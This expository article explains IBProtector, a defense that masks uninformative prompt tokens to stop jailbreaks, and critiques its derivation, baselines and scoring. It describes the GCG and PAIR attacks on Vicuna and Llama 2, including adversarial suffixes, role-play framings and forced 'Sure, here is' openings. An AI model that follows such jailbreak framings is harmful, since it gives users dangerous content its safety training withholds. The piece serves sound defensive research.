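# IBProtector: defending language models against jailbreaks with an information bottleneck

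## Jailbreaks, defenses that alter the prompt, and the information bottleneck

IBProtector, short for Information Bottleneck Protector, is a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts written or optimized to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. A small trained model, the extractor, scores the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each prompt and replaces those it scores as uninformative with full stops. The altered prompt then goes to the target model, the language model being protected, which is left unchanged and should now recognize a harmful request and refuse it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, which they posted in April 2024 and published that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The nine authors worked at Nanjing University, Microsoft Research Asia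 and four other institutions.

### Token-level and prompt-level jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or bomb-making instructions. This training works fairly well when someone asks plainly, but much less well when the request is disguised or has extra text attached. Since 2023, attackers have had software that searches for these disguises automatically.

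Token-level attacks optimize the prompt as a string. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which appends tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them, guided by an open model's gradients, until that model becomes likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. By default, the search takes about 256,000 queries for a single suffix, according to *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). It also requires access to a model's internals, although a suffix that works on one model can work on others.

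Prompt-level attacks keep the prompt readable. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model writes a version of the request, reads the target's reply and tries again. It doesn't need access to the target's internals. The resulting prompts often use role-play. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) includes a PAIR prompt in which the target plays a character in a world where crime is legal, and the plot requires mail fraud.

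The two kinds may have more in common than they appear to. Ji and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, to paraphrase prompts that GCG had produced, and it often turned the gibberish into an ordinary instruction. Of 100 paraphrases, 25 included instructions to use a particular output format, 23 included instructions to write something in the style of computer code, and 17 left out the suffix entirely. Human evaluators were then shown one of Vicuna's responses and two paraphrases, and they picked the paraphrase that belonged to the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So at least some GCG suffixes seem to carry meaning for the model, which matters for any defense that tries to remove "uninformative" tokens.

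### Breaking the attack by altering the prompt

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful answer. The judge can be another language model or a list of refusal phrases, in which case any reply that contains none of the phrases counts as a success.

Robey and colleagues noticed that small changes to a GCG suffix can make it fail. Their suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2, but some ways of changing a tenth of the characters pushed the rate below 1%. A model can still answer an ordinary question with a few typos, so altering every prompt before the model sees it should break the attacks while leaving ordinary questions answerable. This defense doesn't require retraining the model or identifying which prompts are attacks.

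SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous block. The changes can land anywhere in the prompt because SmoothLLM cannot detect where an adversarial suffix starts or whether there is one. The target model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the majority group.

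How much the vote helps depends on how often a single altered copy defeats the attack. Call that probability $p$, and let $N$ be the number of copies. With a simple majority vote, the chance that the defense holds is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, p^{t} (1-p)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this comes to 99.4% when $p = 0.8$ but only 36.7% when $p = 0.4$, which is worse than the 40% chance with one altered copy. Voting therefore helps only if a single alteration already works often enough.

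Robey and colleagues turn the formula into a guarantee by assuming that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this strict assumption rarely holds in practice and replaces it with a probabilistic one. Fluent attacks are a harder case, because there is no obvious reason why some typos would make a well-written role-play fail. SmoothLLM only about halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced it far more on GPT-3.5.

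RA-LLM, the system introduced in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023), deletes whole tokens instead. It first gives the target model the unaltered prompt and rejects the request if the model refuses. Otherwise, it makes 20 copies, drops a random 30% of the tokens from each, and rejects the request if the model refuses more than 20% of the copies (at least five). If the prompt passes, the user receives the model's answer to the original prompt rather than to an altered copy.

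That low threshold makes RA-LLM much stricter than a majority vote. Suppose again that the model refuses 40% of the altered copies of an attack. RA-LLM will then reject the attack about 95% of the time. This strictness also makes it more likely to reject harmless prompts. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can lose a word and become "Do you apples?" The model may then reply that it cannot answer, which the check counts as a refusal. If that happened to 15% of a harmless question's copies, RA-LLM would wrongly reject the question about one time in six. To track these errors, Cao and colleagues report a benign answering rate (BAR), the share of harmless questions that the model does not refuse. Liu and colleagues use the same measure.

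Ji and colleagues try to avoid the mangling altogether. Their method, Semantic Smooth, has a language model rewrite the prompt in ways that should keep its meaning. There are seven rewritings:

- correcting the spelling
- putting verbs in the past tense
- substituting synonyms
- translating
- summarizing
- paraphrasing
- reformatting as markdown

The target model answers each rewritten copy, and a majority vote decides, as in SmoothLLM. Different rewrites work against different attacks. Spelling correction tends to destroy a GCG suffix but does almost nothing to a PAIR prompt, which has no misspellings. Summarizing can remove PAIR's fictional frame and leave only the request. One version of Semantic Smooth therefore trains a small network to choose the type of rewrite. The network learned to favor summarizing and reformatting for attacks and lighter edits for harmless instructions.

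### What Liu and colleagues wanted to improve

Liu and colleagues criticize these methods because random changes may miss the tokens that make the jailbreak work, and rewriting with a large language model is too expensive. In their conference slides, they add that random changes can lose key information.

Random deletion can't selectively remove an attack phrase and keep the words that a question needs. When RA-LLM drops 30% of tokens, any given token survives in 70% of the copies, so an attack that depends on a single phrase will often remain intact in a copy. If the prompt is long, a question whose meaning depends on five particular words keeps all five in only about 17% of copies.

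The complaint about extra computation is fair to Semantic Smooth, which needs one generation to rewrite each copy and another to answer it, and Ji and colleagues concede the point. The complaint applies less clearly to RA-LLM, which reads only the first few tokens of each reply and stops once it has seen enough refusals. Cao and colleagues measured less than 20% extra time, but they used 150 attack prompts, where refusals come quickly and the check can stop early. RA-LLM has to check all 20 copies of a harmless prompt, so ordinary traffic probably takes more extra time than they measured.

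What Liu and colleagues wanted, then, was a cheap way to choose which tokens to alter. For a criterion they turned to information theory.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

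$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$, on average, once $X$ is known. It is never negative, and it comes out the same with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged.

In a simple example, a chatbot receives only four prompts, all equally likely. Each asks for either help hot-wiring a stranger's car or a bread recipe, in either a polite or a rude tone. The prompt $X$ has an entropy of 2 bits, one for the request and one for the tone. The right response $Y$ is to refuse to help with the car and to give the bread recipe, whatever the tone, so $Y$ has an entropy of 1 bit. The request determines the right response, so it shares 1 bit of mutual information with $Y$, while the tone is independent of $Y$ and shares none.

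### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal while keeping the relevant information. The older theory of lossy compression requires the engineer to specify in advance which errors count as bad, and nobody knows how to do that for signals like speech. They instead defined relevant information as information about a second variable. If that variable is the words spoken, a transcript is an excellent compression of a recording because it has far lower entropy than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words. The same transcript may be useless if the variable is the speaker's identity.

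In IBProtector the signal is the prompt $X$, the compressed version is a shortened prompt $X_{\text{sub}}$, and the variable that defines relevance is the expected response $Y$. Liu and colleagues look for the shortened prompt that minimizes

$$\alpha\, I(X; X_{\text{sub}}) - I(Y; X_{\text{sub}}).$$

The term $I(X; X_{\text{sub}})$ measures how much of the original prompt survives. It enters with a plus sign, so minimizing it favors a shorter prompt. The term $I(Y; X_{\text{sub}})$ measures how much the shortened prompt reveals about the expected response. It enters with a minus sign, so keeping relevant material lowers the total. The weight $\alpha$ on the first term sets the trade-off between the two. Tishby and colleagues instead put a weight, $\beta$, on the relevance term, which gives the same trade-off when $\alpha = 1/\beta$.

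For the four-prompt chatbot the whole calculation fits in a table. Lower totals are better.

| Shortened prompt keeps | Bits about X | Bits about Y | Total at α = 0 | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and tone | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Request only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Tone only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the best choice is to keep the request and drop the tone, which is the desired result. At $\alpha = 0$ brevity doesn't count, so the full prompt ties with the request alone. At $\alpha = 2$ the best choice is to delete everything.

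Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that the collapse at high $\alpha$ applies to information bottlenecks in general. A compressed version of $X$ cannot carry more information about $Y$ than it carries about $X$ itself, so $I(Y; X_{\text{sub}}) \le I(X; X_{\text{sub}})$. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, the objective cannot fall below zero, and keeping nothing achieves zero. Collapse can also happen when $\alpha$ is below 1. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping a fifth of the labels, and it learned nothing until $\beta$ passed 3.25, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.31. A noisier link between input and response requires a lower $\alpha$.

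Liu and colleagues define $Y$ as the response the target model should give, which is a refusal when the prompt is harmful and a normal answer when it is harmless. This can differ from what an attacked model would actually produce, so the definition affects which parts of the prompt are informative. A GCG suffix that amounts to "write this as code" helps predict what a jailbroken model will write, but it has no bearing on whether the request deserves a refusal, so it is uninformative about $Y$.

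Deleting tokens from a prompt can never add information about the expected response $Y$. A jailbreak prompt usually still contains the harmful request, so an ideal reader of the full text would know to refuse. The jailbreak works because the target model is not an ideal reader. Liu and colleagues train the extractor by scoring each shortened prompt on how well the target model predicts the expected response from it, so a shortened prompt can score higher than the full one. They point out that even with $\alpha = 0$, which removes any pressure to shorten the prompt, training might not leave a jailbreak prompt whole, because the target model is unlikely to refuse the whole prompt. An "informative" token is therefore one that helps a particular target model arrive at the right response, and another model might need different tokens.

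## How IBProtector masks a prompt and learns what to mask

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a harmless trivia question whose answer is hush puppies. The question describes an American food made from small pieces of cornmeal bread, deep fried or baked, and lists its ingredients, including flour, eggs, spring onion and peppers.

The extractor that processes this question consists of TinyLlama-1.1B, an open language model, and a one-layer neural network on top of it. TinyLlama converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and the added layer converts that list into a keep-probability between 0 and 1. IBProtector then randomly decides whether to keep each token, using that token's keep-probability, and records the decisions as ones and zeros in the mask $M$. The published algorithm samples a mask in ordinary use as well as in training, so the same question can be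 masked differently each time.

The masked prompt is

$$\widetilde{X} = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot \mu,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position and $\mu$ is the filler token. In other words, a token with a 1 stays and a token with a 0 becomes a full stop.

IBProtector leaves the first 16 words of the hush puppies question unchanged. After that, it cuts "ingredients" to "redients" and "peppers" to "ppers", and removes "spring onion" entirely. It can remove part of a word because many tokens are only fragments of words. The target model still answers "hush puppies", and its reply mentions spring onion, which must have come from its training.

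TinyLlama processes text from left to right, so a token's keep-probability depends only on that token and the ones before it. A role-play introduction can therefore change how the extractor scores the harmful request that follows, but a GCG suffix can't, because it comes after the request.

### What happens to an attack

The mask can leave parts of an attack in place. In one example, the prompt is a request for Vicuna to teach people how to manipulate stock prices, followed by a GCG suffix. The mask removes the word "how" and leaves the rest of the request readable. It breaks up the suffix, but "ancient", "Mountains" and "Plan" remain. Vicuna answered the original prompt but refuses the masked one.

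A PAIR prompt tells Vicuna to act as a hacker working for activists and to begin its reply with "Sure, here is a strategy". Masking removes or damages about a third of the words. Most of the instruction about how to begin remains, but Vicuna refuses this prompt too.

IBProtector leaves refusal to the target model, which has to recognize the harmful request in the masked prompt. The request usually stays visible after masking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense relies primarily on the target model, and they expect better-aligned models to make better use of the masked prompts. The method should therefore do little for a model with no safety training.

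Some refusals seem to come from confusion instead. One PAIR prompt aimed at Llama 2 reads like an ordinary question from someone who wants more people to see their work online. Llama 2 answers the original but refuses the masked version, which is missing words like "content" and "guide", on the grounds that the question is unclear and could be harmful.

### The training objective

The training set has 1,200 prompts, with 400 from GCG, 400 from PAIR and 400 ordinary trivia questions, each paired with an expected response. The target model stays frozen. Training usually changes only the added layer and the last layer of TinyLlama, and it takes about 15 to 25 minutes.

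Nobody can compute the mutual information terms of the information bottleneck directly for long texts. Liu and colleagues also worry that the compression term can favor common function words over informative ones. They therefore minimize a substitute:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_M + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}).$$

The informativeness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ is a proxy for relevance to the expected response, and the compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_M$ is a proxy for compression. The continuity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ discourages masks that change abruptly between neighboring tokens. The defaults are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

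**Informativeness.** This loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = \sum_{t}\big[-\ln q_t(Y_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\big].$$

Here $Y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the expected response, and $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the target model's probabilities for that token, given the earlier part of the response. The model computes $q_t$ from the masked prompt and $p_t$ from the original. The first part measures how badly the target model predicts the expected response from the masked prompt. An expected token that the model gives a probability of 80% adds 0.22 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and one it gives 1% adds 4.6 nats.

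The second part keeps the model's predictions close to those it would make from the original prompt. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Liu and colleagues added this part because the first part alone can cause "signaling", where an extractor encodes clues to the answer in its pattern of masking instead of picking out meaningful words. They also cite evidence that the first part alone hurts performance on normal questions.

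Staying close to the original predictions makes sense for harmless questions, but in an attack the original prompt is the one that jailbreaks the model, so the second part of the loss works against the first. Suppose the model can begin its reply only by refusing or by complying, and the original attack leaves a 1% chance of refusal. A mask that raises this chance to 80% cuts the first part from 4.6 to 0.22 nats but raises the second from 0 to about 3.2, so the total falls only to 3.4. The total is lowest, at about 2.0, when the chance of refusal is around 28%. Real models choose among thousands of tokens, and an extractor cannot set this chance freely, so the example shows only that the second part favors a lower chance of refusal, not how much lower. The tests of the loss settings vary $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $r$ but not the weight on this second part.

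**Compactness.** Writing $\pi_t$ for the keep-probability of token $t$ and $T$ for the number of tokens, the compactness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_M = \ell(\pi_1) + \dots + \ell(\pi_T), \qquad \ell(\pi) = \pi \ln(\pi/r) + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}.$$

This loss is the KL divergence between the extractor's distribution over which tokens to keep and a reference distribution that keeps each token with probability $r$ (0.5 by default). It is zero when all of the extractor's keep-probabilities equal $r$ and grows as they move away from $r$.

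**Continuity.** The last term averages the jumps between neighboring keep-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2}.$$

The square root of the squared jump is the jump's size. A mask that keeps or drops whole phrases therefore scores better than one that alternates between keeping and dropping.

Suppose three tokens have keep-probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At $r = 0.5$, the first and last each add 0.37 nats to the compactness loss and the middle one adds nothing, for a total of about 0.74. The two differences of 0.4 between neighboring tokens give a continuity loss of $0.8/3$, or about 0.27. Together the two losses add $0.5 \times (0.74 + 0.27)$, or about 0.50, to the overall loss.

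The compactness loss is a sum over tokens, while the continuity loss is an average. If the same three values repeat across 300 tokens, the compactness loss rises to about 74, but the continuity loss cannot exceed 1. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that changing $\lambda$ made little difference.

### Learning through a yes-or-no mask

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, relies on calculating how a small change in each keep-probability would change the loss. But a coin flip decides whether each token is kept, and moving a keep-probability from 0.60 to 0.61 almost never changes the result of a particular flip, so the loss usually stays the same and the extractor gets no signal.

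IBProtector uses a workaround called a straight-through estimator. On the forward pass, the target model receives a yes-or-no mask. On the backward pass, the training software treats the mask as if it had varied smoothly with the keep-probabilities, which gives an approximate gradient. If that gradient indicates that keeping less of a token would lower the loss, training lowers the token's keep-probability. Liu and colleagues concede that the technique lacks a strong theoretical basis, but it has worked well in many fields.

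IBProtector replaces masked tokens with full stops instead of deleting them, partly because the gradient has to flow through something at each masked position. Training this way requires access to the target model's gradients, and the extractor has to split text into the same tokens as the target model.

### What the compactness loss limits

The printed formula for $\mathcal{L}_M$ is not an upper bound on $I(X; X_{\text{sub}})$, the information that the shortened prompt carries about the original, although Liu and colleagues derive it as one. If $r$ and every keep-probability are 0.5, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is zero. An upper bound of zero would mean that the shortened prompt carries no information about the original, but it keeps half the tokens on average.

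For example, suppose a prompt has one token, which is equally likely to be "bread" or "car", and the keep-probability is 0.5. Half the time the token comes through and gives 0.69 nats of information. The other half, a full stop replaces it and gives none. The average is 0.35 nats, but $\mathcal{L}_M$ is still zero.

The loss bounds $I(X; M)$, the mutual information between the prompt $X$ and the mask $M$, which is zero if the mask is chosen by coin flips that ignore the prompt. To extend this bound to the shortened prompt $X_{\text{sub}}$, the derivation assumes a chain $X \to M \to X_{\text{sub}}$, in which the prompt affects the shortened prompt only through the mask. But $X_{\text{sub}}$ is the prompt multiplied by the mask, so it also depends on $X$ directly.

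IBProtector adapts the formula from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. Their extractor keeps or drops the connections in a graph, such as the bonds in a molecule. A connection is either there or not, so a yes-or-no variable describes it fully. A token that survives the mask reveals more, because the target model also sees which token it is. The graph formula also includes a constant that training cannot change, so a sum of zero over the connections doesn't imply zero information.

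*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) works out the missing term for text. It masks whole sentences to find the parts of a document that explain a model's decision. For each piece of text $x$, the missing term is the keep-probability times $-\ln p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of that text. In the bread-or-car example this is $0.5 \times 0.69$, or 0.35 nats, the amount $\mathcal{L}_M$ missed.

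Paranjape and colleagues also leave this term out of their training loss, on the assumption that it averages to a constant. They warn that the remaining loss doesn't necessarily remove information about the input, since a mask of all ones doesn't depend on the input and passes everything. To avoid this, they set the equivalent of $r$ between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the task, and keep only that share of the sentences at test time. IBProtector uses a higher $r$ and doesn't cap the share of the prompt it keeps at test time.

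In practice, $\mathcal{L}_M$ penalizes selectivity. At the default settings, moving a keep-probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1 adds 0.35 nats to the overall loss. Leaving continuity aside, the move is worthwhile only if it reduces the informativeness loss by more than that. For a token that makes no difference to the response, a keep-probability of 0.5 therefore gives the lowest loss, which would explain why parts of a GCG suffix survive. Miao and colleagues similarly say that their own loss adds randomness to the parts that don't matter and does not limit how much the extractor keeps. Their default $r$ is 0.7.

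It also changes the effect of a very large $\alpha$. A true information bottleneck would delete everything, while IBProtector would drift toward masking a random half of every prompt, which is close to the random alteration it was meant to improve on.

Liu and colleagues compared the trained extractor's masked prompts with the originals using METEOR and BERTScore, two standard measures of text similarity. The masked prompts scored above 0.75 on both, about the same as prompts with 10% random masking. They take this as evidence that the original information survives. It also suggests that the compression is mild, but the comparison is rough because the random masking came from SmoothLLM, which alters characters. Altering 10% of characters at random would damage about four in ten five-letter words. Their conference slides list measuring the amount of compression as future work.

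### Tests of the design

Liu and colleagues tested different values of $r$ and $\alpha$ using PAIR attacks on Vicuna. Lowering $r$ masked more tokens and reduced both the ASR and the BAR. When too little text is left, the target model may reply that it is sorry but the question is unclear. Their scoring counts any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so this reply counts as a successful defense if the prompt is an attack and as a false alarm if it is harmless. A large $\alpha$ also sharply reduced the BAR, as one would expect if the mask was becoming random.

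The choice of filler token involves a similar trade-off.

| Filler token | Vicuna, PAIR ASR | Vicuna, BAR | Llama 2, PAIR ASR | Llama 2, BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
| Random token | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |
| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |

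Random filler gives the lowest ASR. On Llama 2, it lets through 2 of 120 attacks, compared with 20 for full stops. But it also makes Llama 2 refuse about a third of the harmless questions, probably because random words make them hard to understand. Liu and colleagues chose the full stop for its high BAR.

They also report that a statistical test found no significant difference between the fillers ($p = 0.54$). That test ranks the fillers across all the measures together, so a filler that does very well on ASR and very badly on BAR can look average. I would not conclude from this result that the choice of filler doesn't matter.

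A larger extractor brought little benefit. With Llama 2 as the target, replacing TinyLlama with Llama-2-7B lowered PAIR's ASR from 16.7% to 15.0%, a difference of two prompts, and raised GCG's from 0.8% to 2.5%. Using Vicuna-7B instead raised PAIR's ASR to 22.5%. Training all of the extractor's parameters sometimes worked less well than training only some of them, which Liu and colleagues think may be due to the small training set.

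By default, IBProtector decides whether to keep each token independently. In an autoregressive variant, each keep-probability depends on the mask's previous five decisions, so the extractor must choose tokens one after another, which adds about 21% to inference time. On Vicuna, this variant raised the benign answering rate from 96.5% to 99.2%, but PAIR's attack success rate also rose from 19.2% to 24.2% and GCG's from 1.7% to 9.2%.

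### An untested version for closed models

The training described above needs gradients from the target model, which companies don't provide for closed models like GPT-4. For these models, Liu and colleagues propose reinforcement learning. The extractor would mask a prompt, the closed model would reply, and the extractor would receive a reward based on how well the reply matched the expected response. Training would keep the compactness and continuity losses and add a KL penalty to keep the extractor close to a reference version of itself.

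They never tested this version. They explain that attacks on closed models succeeded too rarely and that reinforcement learning would need a lot of data.

The reward they print also appears to have the wrong sign:

$$\text{reward} = -\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|^2\,\|v\|^2}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are vectors that represent the meaning of the expected response and of the model's actual reply. If both have length 1, a reply identical to the expected response gets a reward of $-1$, and an unrelated one gets about 0. Since training maximizes the reward, it would push the extractor toward replies unlike the expected response.

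The minus sign may come from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues cite its training setup as their inspiration. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues train a model to write varied attack prompts, and one of their rewards has the same form, including the minus sign and the unusual squared lengths in the denominator. The minus sign is correct in their reward because the goal is to produce prompts unlike the earlier ones, but it would have to be removed for IBProtector.

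## Results against GCG and PAIR, effect on harmless questions, and cost

The main tests of IBProtector use AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, threats, misinformation and dangerous advice. Liu and colleagues ran PAIR and GCG on every request, using the original code for each attack, against two open chat models from 2023, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the extractor on the last 400 prompts from each attack and tested it on the first 120. They also tested it on 230 harmless questions from TriviaQA, the source of the trivia questions used in training.

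The test requests were new to the extractor, but it had trained on attack prompts made by the same software for the same target model. SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and Semantic Smooth had no such training.

Training on the 1,200 prompts doesn't seem to explain the results by itself, though. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the target models on the same prompts, and PAIR still succeeded 62.5% of the time on Vicuna and 47.5% on Llama 2. Fine-tuning may have been a weaker baseline than it could have been, because they used a generic question-and-answer template that neither chat model normally uses.

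### How many attacks got through

The table gives the ASR for each defense, with the number of successful prompts out of 120 in parentheses.

| Defense | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, PAIR | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% (105) | 82.5% (99) | 67.5% (81) | 27.5% (33) |
| SmoothLLM, one copy | 68.3% (82) | 24.2% (29) | 43.3% (52) | 4.2% (5) |
| RA-LLM, one copy | 34.2% (41) | 8.3% (10) | 40.0% (48) | 4.2% (5) |
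| Semantic Smooth, one copy | 20.0% (24) | 1.7% (2) | 40.8% (49) | 10.0% (12) |
| IBProtector | 19.2% (23) | 1.7% (2) | 16.7% (20) | 0.8% (1) |

IBProtector has the lowest ASR, or ties for it, in every column, and its ASR is always far below that of the undefended model. Liu and colleagues' claim of "far surpassing current methods" holds in only one column. On Vicuna, IBProtector and Semantic Smooth differ by one prompt against PAIR and tie against GCG. On Llama 2, the difference between one successful GCG prompt and five could easily be chance.

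The exception is PAIR on Llama 2, where IBProtector let through 20 of 120 prompts and the next best defense, Semantic Smooth, let through 48. The 95% confidence intervals for the share let through are about 11% to 24% for IBProtector and about 32% to 50% for Semantic Smooth, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts.

### Why one copy matters

Liu and colleagues ran SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and Semantic Smooth with one altered copy of each prompt instead of several "to be fair", presumably because IBProtector also calls the target model only once per prompt. They had Semantic Smooth rewrite prompts by summarizing them, citing the original paper's finding that summarizing alone works about as well as the full system.

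This test is reasonable for someone who can make only one call, but it doesn't run the defenses as their designers intended. Robey and colleagues introduced voting because a single altered prompt may fail to stop an attack, even though altered prompts stop attacks on average.

The voting formula gives a rough estimate of how much SmoothLLM lost by using only one copy. With one copy, it stopped 75.8% of the GCG prompts on Vicuna. If every prompt had that same chance of failing, a vote over ten copies would stop 98.3% and leave an ASR of 1.7%, the same as IBProtector's. This is a best case, because some real attacks will still work after most alterations. Against PAIR on Vicuna, one copy stopped only 31.7% of prompts, and under the same assumption a vote over ten would stop only 18%. Even if the chances varied across prompts in the most favorable way, ten copies could stop no more than about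 44%. With its normal settings, SmoothLLM might therefore have matched IBProtector against GCG, but not against PAIR.

RA-LLM probably lost more from using a single copy, because it normally applies a strict threshold of five refusals in 20. On Llama 2, a single copy stopped 60% of PAIR prompts, and the full version might have come close to IBProtector or beaten it. The published averages are not enough to tell, because the full version's result depends on how the refusals were spread across prompts.

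*Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which uses IBProtector as a baseline for a newer defense, repeats the claim that IBProtector defends better than SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and Semantic Smooth, but doesn't mention the single copy.

### What the refusal list counts

Liu and colleagues scored replies with a list of 34 refusal phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an", "unethical" and "illegal".

The list counts a confused "I'm sorry, but it's unclear" as a refusal. That is fair in one sense, since the attacker got nothing, but the model has not recognized a harmful request. The list can also miss real harm, because a reply that explains how to commit a fraud and adds that fraud is illegal counts as a refusal.

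The list can also make attacks look stronger than they are. For example, the PAIR prompt about getting more people to see one's work online is harmless as written, but Llama 2's ordinary marketing advice would count as a successful attack.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this kind of drift as a common source of inflated scores. Attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request, as PAIR does, can produce a prompt that no longer makes the original harmful request. The researchers collected 330 replies to jailbreak prompts from GPT-4o mini, excluding any with an obvious refusal phrase, and labeled an attack successful only if the reply fully answered the original request. Their published accuracy figures imply that 73 of the 330 replies (22%) met this standard, whereas checking against a list of refusal phrases would have counted nearly all 330 as successes.

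The errors also matter when the ASR is very low. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight scoring methods to the same 1,040 replies to GCG prompts, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One was a refusal list almost identical to Liu and colleagues'. On Llama 2 it gave an ASR of 6.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2%. Across both models it counted 68 replies as successful attacks. The annotator disagreed on 27 of these and found seven successful attacks that the list had missed. The experiment had only one annotator and tested no defense, so the error rates may not apply to IBProtector. Still, the gap of 2.5 percentage points on Llama 2 is larger than IBProtector's ASR against GCG on either model.

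If a scoring method made the same errors for every defense, the ranking might survive. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it doesn't. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the true share of attacks that succeed. The share that a judge reports is, on average,

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It makes different kinds of mistakes on each, however, and reports an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

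Defenses that alter prompts could easily cause this problem. Prompts filled with stray characters, prompts filled with full stops and summarized prompts are likely to produce different kinds of odd replies, and a phrase list may classify some more accurately than others. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system. Liu and colleagues did not report such a check, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

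### Two other measures of harm

Liu and colleagues reported two scores that don't depend on the phrase list. For the first, GPT-4 scored each reply against Meta's usage policy, from 1 (declines or steers away from the request) to 5 (fully complies with it). IBProtector had the lowest average of all the defenses for both attacks on both models, which suggests that its lead doesn't come only from the phrase list.

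The GPT-4 scores also suggest that PAIR was much less effective against Llama 2 than its ASR implies. Under the phrase list, 67.5% of the undefended model's replies counted as successful attacks, but their average GPT-4 score was only 1.617. Since the lowest possible score is 1, at most 31% of replies could have scored 3 or more, the level at which the model engages with the request without proper caution.

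IBProtector's clearest win was on these same prompts. Its replies had an average harm score of 1.125, against 1.333 for Semantic Smooth, so at most 6% of IBProtector's replies and 17% of Semantic Smooth's could have scored 3 or more. IBProtector still did better, but there was less harm to prevent than the ASRs of 16.7% and 40.8% suggest.

The second score comes from a reward model, a small network trained to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Liu and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of harm, reasoning that a good answer to a harmful request is a harmful answer. IBProtector again had the lowest averages. But the reward model's scores rank the attacks on undefended Vicuna in the opposite order from GPT-4's. The reward model gives PAIR 4.03 and GCG only 0.24, while GPT-4 gives PAIR 3.01 and GCG 4.30. The reward model's scores are probably useful only for comparing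 defenses against the same attack. They also depend on reply length, so Liu and colleagues scored only the first 500 characters.

### One version of PAIR

PAIR's success rate also depends on its settings, so better scoring alone would not show how well IBProtector handles the attack in general. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR's three standard instruction templates with one to three rounds of rewriting. On Mistral-7B, an open model, the ASR ranged from 17% to 69% across the nine combinations. With three rounds, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%, because the templates worked on partly different requests.

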